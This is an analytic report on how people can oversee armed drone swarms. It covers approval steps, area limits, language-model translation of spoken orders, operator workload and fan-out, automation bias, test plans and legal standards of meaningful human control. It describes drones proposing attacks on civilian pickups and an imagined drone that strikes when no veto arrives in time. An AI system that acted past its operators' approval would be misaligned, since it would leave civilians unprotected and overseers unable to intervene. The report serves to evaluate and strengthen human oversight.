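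An operator who selects "search" also accepts, perhaps without noticing, whatever the designers programmed the swarm to do when it finds something. A mistake does little harm if the swarm then starts tracking the object, but if it starts an attack, the operator made their last decision before anybody had seen the target. A reviewer should list every automatic change of behaviour and check which ones require a person's approval.

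### Approving a plan that the machines propose

In the Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme (CODE), run by the US military research agency DARPA, unmanned vehicles recommended actions to a human supervisor. The supervisor could approve an action, reject it or send the group to collect more data. CODE's project manager did not regard it as a swarm. Its vehicles were sophisticated, shared a common plan and needed little communication, and a person could review and change the plan while the vehicles carried it out.

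Human approval suits decisions that can wait and operations with reliable communications. The machines search and plan, and the human approves or rejects what they propose. However, the human can judge only the options on the screen. A supervisor who rejects a bad target may never learn that the software overlooked a better one, or that it left out a sensor reading that would have cast doubt on its proposal.

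A Swarm Forge trial in June 2026 tested this arrangement. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups outside the operating area. The human commanders rejected the proposals. The Pentagon official who described the trial thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they learned to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

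The approval step caught a mistake that the recognition software and the boundary had not prevented. The official did not say how many wrong proposals the drones made or whether commanders accepted any, so the trial shows that approval can work but not how reliably. The official also described the commanders as somewhere between in and out of the loop, because the drones could find and attack a target autonomously while a commander confirmed the choice. If the attack has to wait for that confirmation, the commander is in the loop in the usual sense of the term.

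Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that a human commander currently always checks a target found by AI before letting a drone strike. He said the technology can already complete the whole process without a person. In such a system, human approval is a setting that can be turned off, so knowing who may turn it off matters as much as knowing who approves a strike.

### Limits of area and time

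When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft, somebody asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed, because the drones worked out their paths in flight. Planners had to get used to asking for a "box" instead, a volume of airspace in which the drones could take any path.

The idea resembled existing military practice. Pilots on some reconnaissance missions already search a defined area for targets known to be there but not yet located. Every military operation is also limited in place and time, partly to keep friendly forces from hitting one another.

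With a limit, the human decides where and for how long the swarm may operate, and the machines decide everything that no other order covers. Limits suit a swarm that will lose its communications link, because each drone can store them on board and apply them without contacting an operator. They restrict where and when mistakes can happen but do little to prevent them. An area drawn around an empty road at dawn may contain a queue of refugees by noon, and the swarm could attack them without breaking its limits. Limits also depend on navigation, since a drone that miscalculates its position can leave the area without detecting that it has left.

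*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test, reported in September 2026, in which a drone chose its own target and bombed it, relying on a human-drawn map that set the area. The test involved a single drone, so it is evidence about this kind of order but not about swarming. A swarm given the same map would also have to decide how many members should attack, and which ones.

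The drones proposed the Chevrolets as targets even though the vehicles were outside the operating area. The boundary may have limited only where the drones flew, or it may have been meant to block the attack at a later stage. A reviewer can find out in a simulation by approving a target outside the area and seeing whether the swarm attacks it.

### What a human subordinate can do

Commanders have always given orders that leave much undecided and relied on subordinates to deal with the gaps. A lieutenant told to secure a village can ask whether that includes searching the houses, or report that the village is full of wounded people and the order no longer makes sense. International law also requires soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

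Engineers can program a swarm to ask for clarification when an order is ambiguous and to reject an order that breaks a stored limit. But someone has to anticipate the problem, whereas a soldier can object on grounds that nobody had listed. Asking for clarification also takes time and requires a working communications link. According to Breaking Defense, the new American control software must instead adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask the human for instructions.

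Human subordinates are not better than swarms in every respect. Soldiers misunderstand orders, carry out unlawful ones and shoot in panic, while a working boundary still applies to a drone that has just lost half its group. The stronger argument for human subordinates is that several people each have a chance to notice a problem. The software in the Ukrainian trench mission saved labour, but it also removed six people who might have noticed that something was wrong. An army that replaces people with software in this way should decide which of the remaining people is responsible for objecting, and give that person the information to do it.

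### Spoken orders and language models

An order given to machines in plain speech sounds like an order to a soldier. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) described it as a technology layer that translates a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into instructions that machines can execute. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in ordinary language instead of clicking through menus. He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

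The aim is for one service member without special training to direct a group of air, ground and sea vehicles. On 19 November the department announced that it had advanced the programme, as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports. The department promised to publish the results once the challenge is complete. Until then, outsiders have no measurement of how often the software misinterprets orders.

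Most of what is known about the companies comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The successful proposals included one from SpaceX and xAI and two from defence companies that named OpenAI as a partner. The vehicle maker Applied Intuition led one of those two. Anthropic also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google won a place and gave it up on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

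The companies set different limits on what their language models would do. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not be used for operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). Anthropic proposed that its model Claude translate the commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but not make targeting or weapons decisions. Several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translating orders, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

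Translating orders is harder to separate from targeting than these descriptions suggest. One sample order in the guidance for companies tells the vehicles to stay where they are, save battery and await new orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or specify whether the vehicles should report it, withdraw or open fire if one crosses. If the language model fills in those gaps, it helps decide whether to attack, even if a separate program later picks the target. Designers can reduce this risk by restricting the model to a fixed list of objects and permitted actions. The model could still select the wrong one, but it could not add a permission that nobody had approved.

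The distinction will become more pressing in the contest's later phases. The first phase covers only software, and later ones use real vehicles. The Pentagon's description then lists "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

A mistranslated order can pass through several steps before it has any effect. The table follows the Line Bravo order through a simplified, illustrative system that is not any competitor's design.

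| Step | Possible error | Where a person could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech becomes text | The software records "Delta" instead of "Bravo" | The operator reads the transcript |
| Text becomes a machine command | A supply truck counts as a threat, or a crossing counts as permission to fire | The operator checks the command itself, with the line on a map and the permitted action spelled out |
| The command becomes a plan for each vehicle | Every drone saves battery and none watches the line | The operator reviews the plan or runs it in a simulation |
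| The plan becomes action | One boat never receives the order | The operator sees which vehicles have confirmed it |

The second step is the most dangerous, because a perfect transcript can still be turned into the wrong command. Repeating the operator's words back would not reveal the error. A summary written from the machine command might, but if the same language model writes it, the model may make the same mistake in reverse, turning "hostile vehicle" back into "threat", and the operator would not see the error. A map and a short list of permitted actions are safer, because ordinary software can produce them directly from the command.

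DIU also requires swarms to stay within constraints that the human operator sets, according to the defence news site NextGen Defense. This protects against a mistranslated order only if the constraints reach the vehicles separately from the order. If an operator speaks the order and its limits into the same microphone, one misreading can corrupt both. A boundary that the operator draws on a map and that the language model cannot alter would still hold.

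AI Spectrum India, a trade news site, describes the orchestrator's output as logged and auditable commands. Investigators could use such a log after an attack to compare what the operator said with what the vehicles received, but it would not prevent the attack. For the last step in the table, DIU's guidance requires the system to give operators a realistic picture of the available communications during the mission, "preventing false assumptions of control". A fluent acknowledgement of "stop" shows the operator that the software recognised the command, but not that a jammed drone ten kilometres away has stopped. The display should show separately whether the drone has stopped.

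### The chain above the operator

By the time an operator gives an order, other people have made most of the decisions that shape it. Strategic commanders allocate forces and restrict how they may be used, and the forces receive concrete tasks at the operational level. Staff gather intelligence, develop possible targets and advise on which weapon to use and under what conditions. A specialist who nominates one target and sets others aside narrows the commander's choice. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli therefore argue that looking only at the final decision to attack misses much of the control that people exercise.

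The authority to use a swarm comes down the chain of command, and a tactical commander normally gives the order to launch. The operator may be that commander or somebody acting on the commander's behalf. People with the same job title may be responsible for different decisions in different armies. Russian commanders are said to develop the course of action themselves, while American commanders leave more of that work to their staff.

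The rules on who may change a swarm's limits after launch are less settled. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treated the command of swarms after deployment as an open question, and DIU's launch announcement did not specify which ranks could alter the orchestrator's constraints. As a starting point, NATO's general definitions allow a commander with tactical command to assign tasks to forces, but only to accomplish the mission that a higher authority has assigned. By that standard, an operator could move a search from one valley to the next if both lay inside the approved area. Adding a third valley outside it would need the agreement of whoever approved the area, or of their delegate.

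Small changes to the box in which a swarm may attack can matter a great deal. If the box is a square with sides of two kilometres, moving each edge outwards by 500 metres more than doubles its area, from four square kilometres to nine. The people who checked the original box for schools and hospitals have not checked the added ground.

A sensible rule would let anyone in the chain of command tighten a limit but require the original authority to approve loosening it. Without that approval, loosening would permit force that nobody above the operator has authorised. The operator should still report any tightening, because it can also do harm, such as when a smaller operating area stops a swarm from protecting troops who rely on it. Switching from approving each target to approving a whole area should count as loosening, since it removes a human decision even if the area's boundaries stay the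 same.

Scharre suggests dividing the work at the bottom of the chain. One controller could monitor the condition of the vehicles, another set the goals, and a third approve high-risk actions such as the use of force. This restores some of the second opinions that automation removes, provided that the third controller can see the sensor pictures and not only a colleague's summary. The division is hard to reconcile with the orchestrator, which is meant to let one untrained person direct everything by voice. A sentence such as the Line Bravo order sets a position, a boundary and a condition for acting, all of which would once have required a written plan. If a junior operator can now give a fleet such an order by voice, the software must be able to identify which parts that operator has the authority to decide.

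## Checking whether a human can supervise a swarm in practice

Software that turns one person's speech into orders for a whole fleet makes commanding easier, but it does not ensure that the person can follow the fleet, notice a mistake and stop it in time. Armies can measure that ability separately.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed it as one way to measure how much attention a robot demands. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* defines. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up.

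Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. In those 60 seconds, the operator can help six other robots for 10 seconds each before returning to the first. The fan-out is therefore 60 ÷ 10 + 1, or seven. Each robot takes a seventh of the operator's time, so seven robots leave no time to answer a colleague or look twice at a doubtful picture. The formula also ignores the time it takes to switch between robots. If the operator needs five seconds to remember what each robot was doing, every visit takes 15 seconds and the fan-out drops to five.

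The formula works reasonably well for independent robots, such as seven drones photographing seven different bridges. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect time to predict how teams of robots would perform, but only "under certain independence assumptions". Those assumptions don't hold for a swarm. One order can redirect forty members at once, and members can cover for each other without help, so the formula may underestimate how many of them one person can supervise. But an average neglect time is of little use when one member's mistake affects its neighbours, or when a jammer puts the whole group in difficulty in the same ten seconds.

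Designers of swarm displays often aim for scale invariance, meaning that a larger swarm is no harder to manage than a small one. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out that operators often still need to look at individual machines, for example to diagnose a fault. They consider it impractical to set a universal limit on swarm size, because the limit varies with the task, the display and the swarm's behaviour. Researchers are also still revising the formulas for estimating how many robots one operator can manage. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found their model more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left unattended. A buyer therefore can't properly judge a manufacturer's claim that one operator can handle fifty drones without knowing what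 the operator was doing with them.

### When it is better to wait

Fan-out counts every second without attention as harmful, but a swarm sometimes does better when its operator leaves it alone. Verbruggen describes this effect, which Walker and colleagues named "neglect benevolence" in 2012. For example, a partly broken-up swarm can scatter further when its operator keeps ordering it to regroup.

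A group of drones may split to pass a building on both sides, which on a map seems to show the group breaking up. If the operator orders it to regroup, both halves may turn back towards the building, when waiting ten more seconds might have let them rejoin on the far side. Verbruggen calls waiting in such cases highly counterintuitive. Operators also find it hard to judge how long to wait, because people cannot easily see how close the members of a consensus-based swarm are to agreement.

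Operators can reasonably wait before steering a swarm, but not when it is about to attack the wrong target. A swarm therefore needs a stop order that works whatever its members are doing when they receive it, and operators need enough practice to tell an untidy manoeuvre from a dangerous one.

### One person and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from the final field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarm tactics, in November 2021. In a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, small commercial drones and ground robots searched buildings and dealt with simulated enemies and explosives. One person, the "swarm commander", directed them from a room without a view of the action, using a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town.

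The commander rarely drove individual robots. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started it in stages, then added ready-made "tactics" such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable robots near the target location. The robots planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could call for replacements.

The "hundred" in the title counts both real and simulated vehicles. On the main days the team laid out between 81 and 93 real vehicles and added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. On 17 November a commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, all of them simulated. The team's largest real fleet, of 140 vehicles, had two commanders. Another OFFSET team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command 150 or more vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

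To measure workload, Adams and colleagues had the commanders wear a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter recorded the noise in the room. Software turned these signals into a workload estimate every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, or 3.1%. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.) At five seconds each, the overload estimates add up to about half an hour in 17 hours.

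The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, the share rose to 16.2% for 35 minutes while the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible in front of invited visitors. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day with high winds and repeated network failures. These spells matter more than the average when supervising weapons, because a person is most likely to have to intervene when several things are going wrong at once.

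The measurements have gaps. The headset could not fit an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, although the job was largely visual. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled in most of its readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress seems to have raised some of the estimates. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

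Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. A crew also watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, ran the software that assigned robots to tasks, and sometimes told the commander which building to survey. The study therefore shows that two experts could direct the robots with a team's support, but it does not show how well an ordinary soldier would do.

Above all, nobody had to make a lethal decision. Printed tags, like large barcodes, stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. Once a camera read a tag correctly, the software looked up its meaning in a table, so there was no doubt about what the object was. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and add to the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the network could carry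 little of it. They expect that even a few video feeds would increase the commander's workload. But a person needs a picture to judge whether a man on a roof is holding a rifle or a pipe.

In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams called the results a first step, not a final solution. Adams had long expected that one person could supervise many robots if the robots handled unexpected events themselves and needed a person less often than every ten minutes. Requiring a person to approve every strike makes the robots more dependent on their supervisor, because a machine has to wait for each approval.

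Newer trials have not filled the gap. In two online studies, Hunt and colleagues showed a total of 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had little consistent effect on accuracy, though viewers tended to report more effort after a small reduction than when the number stayed the same. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

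That is a reason to be careful about giving an operator a second group of drones during a mission. But the viewers only watched, and Hunt and colleagues expect software to do most such watching in practice. The Swarm Forge trial of June 2026, in which commanders rejected proposals to attack civilian pickups, was closer to the real task, though its public account includes no figures for how fast the commanders had to work.

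### How many people approval takes

The workload of approving targets is easy to estimate once the time per decision is known. One such figure comes from Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Lavender was not a swarm, but its operators were in a similar position because the software produced targets faster than people could examine them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats reports that operators spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and often did little more than rubber-stamp the system's recommendations.

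At 20 seconds a decision, one person working without a break handles 180 requests an hour. Swarms may not spread their requests so evenly. If a swarm sends 100 requests in ten minutes, they need 2,000 seconds of attention, and each person has only 600 seconds to give. That works out at 3.3 people, so the unit needs four. More careful checks take more people:

| Time per decision | Requests one person handles in an hour | People needed for 100 requests in ten minutes |
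|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 50 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are based on requests arriving steadily and nobody getting tired. If all 100 arrived at once, four people taking 20 seconds per request would need about eight minutes to clear them. By then the target in the last request may have driven away, or a bus may have stopped next to it.

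A unit with a single operator could answer only 30 of the 100 requests in those ten minutes. If the swarm is set to attack only with approval, it loses some targets because the other 70 requests go unanswered. If it is set to attack unless someone refuses, the operator controls fewer than a third of the attacks.

Designers can reduce the number of approval requests without weakening the human check, for instance by merging five drones' reports of the same truck into one request. Armies want swarms partly to reduce the number of people they need, but careful approval takes enough people to cancel much of that reduction.

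### Automation bias

Hiring enough operators does not guarantee that they will properly check the machine's suggestions. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly weighing the evidence against it. Verbruggen describes operators on "mental autopilot" who neglect doubt and conflicting information. Operators can also trust a machine too little and reject good advice.

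Lavender reportedly had an error rate of about 10%. An operator who made 180 decisions an hour and approved every suggestion from such a system would approve about 18 wrong targets an hour. Because about nine in ten suggestions would be right, the operator could plausibly get used to agreeing.

The display can make operators more likely to accept the software's suggestions. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco compares a screen that shows a 95% probability that the target is an enemy with one that emphasizes the 5% probability that it is not. Operators may respond differently to the two screens, although the probabilities are equivalent. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, adds that software has already filtered, combined and ranked whatever the operator sees. An operator who checks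 a suggestion against the screen may therefore be checking it against evidence that the same software selected.

To measure how well an operator catches a swarm's targeting errors, a tester has to plant proposals known to be wrong and count how many the operator rejects. The approval rate is not enough. Suppose a swarm proposes 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. An operator who studies the pictures and rejects exactly those ten has the same 90% approval rate as one who rejects ten at random and, on average, lets nine wrong targets through. The tester should also count the correct proposals that the operator rejects, since an operator could catch every error by rejecting everything.

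### A veto with seconds to use it

Trabucco's article opens with an imagined attack by a single drone. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and two seconds later the drone attacks without an answer. Six noncombatants die.

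The operator had the formal power to refuse the request, but only 14 seconds to understand it, study the scene and decide. That is less than the 20 seconds that made Lavender's operators seem to approve targets without real review. The drone would also proceed if it received no reply, so an operator who was still deciding when the time ran out had in effect approved the request. If a swarm sent ten such requests together, one operator would have 1.4 seconds for each.

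*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. If a system's design leaves its operator too little time or information to intervene, the operator is not in control but may still get the blame.

Trabucco draws a different lesson from the story and argues, like Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, that looking only at the operator misses the control that other people exercise. Developers had already set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner had decided to use it in that region and to allow strikes in remote areas. Those people had much more time than the operator. Choosing to use an autonomous weapon over open sea or empty desert may protect more civilians than anything an operator can do from a console.

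Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. They say that planners have time to think, but must work with older and less certain information. People controlling the swarm in real time can use everything known at that moment, but may not have time to think it through.

Trabucco is right that planners had the better chance to prevent these deaths. They could have ruled that the vehicle must not attack without an answer, and they could have ended the strike area a kilometre from the nearest house. At an assumed 15 metres a second, the vehicle would have left that area more than a minute before it reached any homes.

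Planners often accept a risk because they expect an operator to veto mistakes later. Someone then has to show that the veto works. If trials show that operators cannot use it in time, the planners should set limits that would be acceptable without a veto, even if they consider the planning itself a form of human control.

### A test plan

A trial of supervision should use the people who will operate the swarm, in the numbers the unit will actually have. It should include the busiest ten minutes the unit expects and several hours in which almost nothing happens. Verbruggen notes that supervising a machine is less tiring than controlling it directly, but more boring, and that a supervisor who has to take over in an emergency needs time to work out what is going on. A good test is therefore to introduce a fault in the third hour of a quiet shift.

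For each proposed attack, the operator needs to see the sensor picture, how old it is, why the software chose the object, and any evidence against that choice. The screen should also show how much time is left to answer and what the swarm will do if nobody does. Across the swarm, it should show which members are in contact and when each last reported.

The age of the information is easy to overlook. One OFFSET commander recalled a period when position reports ran at least half a minute late: "We were flying blind." In half a minute, a drone moving at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres. Checking information also takes time, and *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* warns that even a delay of seconds can be a hindrance when conditions change quickly.

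A tester can check what operators have understood by freezing the screen without warning and asking them what the swarm is about to attack and which of its members nobody can contact. The tester then compares their answers with the recorded facts.

Checking whether a stop order arrives in time means measuring from when the mistake becomes visible, not from when the operator presses the button. For example, the operator might take four seconds to notice the mistake and three to decide, the network two to deliver the order, and the drone one to respond. Stopping would then take ten seconds, and an attack that takes eight seconds from start to impact would already be over.

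Testers should record how long the slowest drone takes to respond to an order to stop, because an average can hide one drone that carries on. If each drone in a swarm of 100 has a 99% chance of receiving the order in time, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them receive it in time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, each drone would need about a 99.95% chance.

OFFSET showed how an ordinary fault can block an order. On 17 November, one model of drone began falling out of the sky in high winds soon after the commander launched the mission at 13:31. Colleagues urged the commander to bring those drones back, but the display was receiving no data from the vehicles, and the commander could not send orders until it did. The recall attempts began at 13:37. A stop order should therefore have a separate route that still works when the main display fails.

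Testers should send the order to stop while the swarm is searching, while it is splitting up and while it is closing in on a target. They also need to define "stop", because a ground robot can halt, but an aircraft has to keep flying or land somewhere, and there may be people underneath.

To check what swarm members do when they lose contact, the tester should cut the link at different moments and see whether they follow the behaviour the commander chose. In OFFSET, drones that finished a task flew back to the launch area by themselves, while ground robots waited where they were. Neither behaviour is automatically safe in war. For example, an armed drone that flies home may bring a live weapon back to its crew.

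| When contact fails | What the commander must decide before launch | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swarm finds a target | Whether members keep searching, wait or return | A member begins an attack that needed approval |
| After a person approves an attack | How long the approval lasts | A member attacks after the approval has expired |
| After only some members receive a stop order | Whether they pass it on to the rest | A member that receives the order from a neighbour keeps attacking |
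| Between two halves of the swarm | Which half keeps the task | Both halves attack the same target, or one picks a new target without permission |

The tester should then restore the link. A drone that reconnects after ten minutes may still hold an old order, and it should check whether the order still applies before carrying it out.

The reviewer has to decide before the trial which results count as failure, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards. An attack on a planted civilian object should count as a failure even if the operator approved it, since the purpose of approval is to catch such mistakes. Any attack after the deadline for stopping should also count as a failure. A comfortable average workload for the operator should not make up for either failure.

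A small trial in which operators miss nothing is weak evidence that they rarely miss errors. If operators catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because operators with that miss rate would catch 30 in a row about one time in twenty. If they catch all of 300 planted errors, the same reasoning puts their miss rate at no more than about 1%. Even at 1%, an operator who handles 180 proposals an hour, one in ten of them wrong, would approve a wrong attack about every five and a half hours.

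A failed trial does not have to rule out the swarm. The unit can try again with more operators, fewer drones or a cap on the number of requests, and the reviewer can approve only the conditions that passed. If a team of four operators kept up but a team of three did not, the swarm has to send fewer requests whenever one of the four is missing. The tester should ask one operator to leave the room halfway through a trial and check whether the number of requests falls.

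## Deciding how much human control is enough

Even if a trial establishes that four operators catch planted errors and stop every drone in time, it cannot establish that this is as much human control as law or morality requires. Philosophers, lawyers and governments have proposed rival standards, and the same swarm can meet one and fail another.

Suppose twelve drones each carry a camera and two small bombs. Their commander orders them to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers in a three-by-four-kilometre area during the next 30 minutes, with no more than four engagements. Nobody knows where the launchers are. The drones share what they see, bid for targets and take over the tasks of any that are lost. An operator can watch them and order them to stop, but jamming often cuts the radio link, and the drones carry on without it.

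### Control over individual attacks

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group wanted people to have this control over each individual attack, with adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why an object had been identified as a target. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added in a 2016 briefing paper that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time.

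The commander took a positive action to start the twelve drones, but nobody has looked at any of the launchers. Whether that is enough control depends on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, and sets no limit on how long one may last. If the whole half-hour is a single attack, the commander's order might cover it. If the strike on each launcher is a separate attack, somebody has to examine each launcher, and the drones must hold their fire whenever the link fails.

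Critics object that the strict reading amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, though it is presented as a condition for using them. It could also prohibit weapons that navies have relied on for decades. Sari (2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, which detects, tracks and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. Defenders of the standard can reply that an attack can include more than a single shot. A crew that switches on Phalanx in open sea knows what the gun will fire at, roughly when, and what else is nearby.

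That reply works for the ship, but the swarm's commander can use it too, to call a half-hour search a single attack. Moyes has warned against stretching the idea of an attack in this way, because each human judgement then covers more that nobody has looked at. A reviewer who applies the standard to a swarm should therefore first decide the size of an attack, based on how much ground and time one person's knowledge can cover.

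### Responding to human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for control, which they apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than to the operator alone. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

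A reviewer can test tracking by parking the same mock launcher in an empty field and then beside a marked ambulance. If the twelve drones attack the same way both times, they are not responding to a reason their commander surely has. Tracing is harder for a swarm than for a single drone. The commander knows the order and the engineers know the bidding formula, but perhaps nobody understands what the group will do when four of its members lose contact. In that case the swarm is outside meaningful human control, even if an operator is watching it on live video.

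The main objection is that a machine could satisfy both conditions and still kill with nobody present. People's reasons can also conflict. The commander may want a launcher destroyed at once, while the legal adviser wants to wait until a family has driven past. Defenders answer that presence is a poor measure of control, since a driver asleep at the wheel is also present. They add that the law already ranks some of the conflicting reasons.

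In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers can design for. One property is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The operator of the twelve drones would not meet this requirement during jamming, when they would still be formally in charge of drones that could not receive their commands. The ambulance test is also limited, because it covers only the reasons that testers thought of.

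### Levels that depend on the mission

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. They say the human should catch the machine's errors, be accountable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. Their scale of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, has five levels. At the highest level, a person selects and attacks every target. At the second, a person chooses from targets the machine suggests. At the third, a person approves the machine's selection, and at the fourth, a person can only override it. At the lowest level, the machine carries out its mission with no further human involvement.

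The level of human control a weapon needs depends on what it is for, where it operates and how it behaves. The strictest levels apply by default, and states would have to agree on exceptions, such as defence against incoming missiles.

While the link works, the operator can override the twelve drones, which puts the swarm on the second-lowest level of human control. If jamming cuts the link, the swarm drops to the lowest level. If only five drones lose contact, the swarm is on two levels at once. Searching inhabited countryside is not missile defence, so under this model a person would have to decide on each target, and the drones would have to hold fire when out of contact.

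The main objection is that somebody has to write the rules that match missions to levels of human control, and no list can cover every mission. The proposed default answers this by applying strict control to any unlisted mission. Governments that want flexibility will dislike the default more than the list. Under the model, the level of control already varies with context, but a state at war cannot decide by itself which context applies.

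### Command given in advance

Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) adapts the advance care directive from medicine, which patients write while they are well to tell doctors what to do if they later cannot decide. Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for machines that will act too fast, or for too long, for a person to follow. The commander would then have time to deliberate beforehand, and the directive would apply that decision during the attack.

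This standard is the easiest for the twelve drones to meet, because the commander has specified the type of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements. A good directive would also state what the drones must do near a school and when the order expires.

The objection is that facts change after the commander signs the order. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, one every 20 minutes on average. The chance that none arrives during a 30-minute mission is e^(−30/20), or about 22%. If the order lapses after five minutes unless the commander renews it with fresh information, the chance that none arrives in that time rises to about 78%. Over open sea, where a boat might pass once in ten hours, the chance that none arrives during a 30-minute order is about 95%. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a patient's directive applies to the patient's own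 body, while a commander's order affects people who haven't consented to it.

Supporters of advance command can reply that relying on a human veto during an attack is often worse, as it was for the operator who had 14 seconds to veto a strike. This is a reason to use advance command in places where little changes, but it does not justify an order that stays in force for a long time in a busy place.

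### The Geneva draft, applied to the twelve drones

Governments have tried to write a standard of their own in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. From 2024, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, guided the talks with a "rolling text" that he kept revising. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. Section III, paragraph 7 lists five measures, A to E, that states "should" take to ensure it. The consensus was provisional, on the understanding that no part of the text was final until the whole text was.

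The draft's first section treats an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target. Twelve drones that pool their data and divide their tasks could therefore count as one weapon. The commander's choice of rocket launchers as the target does not exclude them, because the draft covers systems whose target parameters a person has set.

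**A: a responsible chain of command.** The draft requires a human to assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions, and to give ethical considerations due regard. The twelve drones have a commander, but it is unclear when this assessment must happen. The draft could be read as allowing a legal adviser to study the software's error rates and the map before the drones launch and conclude that attacks on launchers in this area would be lawful, or as requiring the adviser to judge the attack on each launcher. Choosing between these readings is nearly the same as choosing between Devitt's standard and Article 36's.

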